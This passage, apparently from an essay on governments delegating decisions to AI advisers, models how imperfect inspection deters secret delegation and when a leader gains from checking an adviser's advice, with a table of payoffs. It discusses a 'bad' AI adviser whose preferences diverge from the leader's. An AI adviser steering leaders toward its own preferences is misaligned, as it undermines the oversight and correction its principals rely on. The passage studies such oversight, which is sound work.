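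Checks like these don't have to be very good to be useful. In the delegation game described earlier, a government that secretly delegates gains 1 point. If the other government finds out and delegates too, the cheat is 2 points worse off in every later round. If a round lasts a year and the rivalry has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each one, the cheat can expect nine more rounds and stands to lose 18 points. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 1 in 18, or about 6 per cent a year.

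That result depends on being able to retaliate later. If a single year's lead could settle the contest for good, a 6 per cent chance of discovery would deter nobody. False alarms are a problem too. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest government one year in twenty, two honest governments have only a 36 per cent chance of getting through ten years without an accusation.

### When safeguards leave a faction worse off

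Safeguards can also harm a faction more than the problem they prevent. A government that checks everything its adviser says gains little from having an excellent one, and its people may overrule good advice, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A small country may not be able to afford six spare negotiators and a second AI system. If it pays for them anyway and signs worse treaties for ten years, its leaders will still be firmly in charge, but the country will be weaker.

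Aghion and Tirole's model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The table shows a leader's net benefit with an adviser that knows the answer 99 per cent of the time. A good adviser prefers what the leader would prefer in 90 per cent of cases, and a bad one in 20 per cent.

| Share of decisions the leader works out herself | With a good adviser | With a bad adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.90 | 0.28 |
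| 50% | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Working out every decision herself protects the leader from a bad adviser but leaves her no better off than having no adviser. Working out half leaves her 0.08 worse off if the adviser is good and 0.19 better off if it is bad, so it is worth doing if she puts the chance of a bad adviser above a little under 30 per cent. If she puts it at 5 per cent, working out half loses her more than it saves, at least if a bad adviser would lead to worse decisions rather than a catastrophe she can't undo.

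She needs a basis for that estimate other than her adviser's assurances. If she never checks anything, she can't learn whether the figure is 5 per cent or 50, so a few random checks are worth the effort even when she believes her adviser is good.
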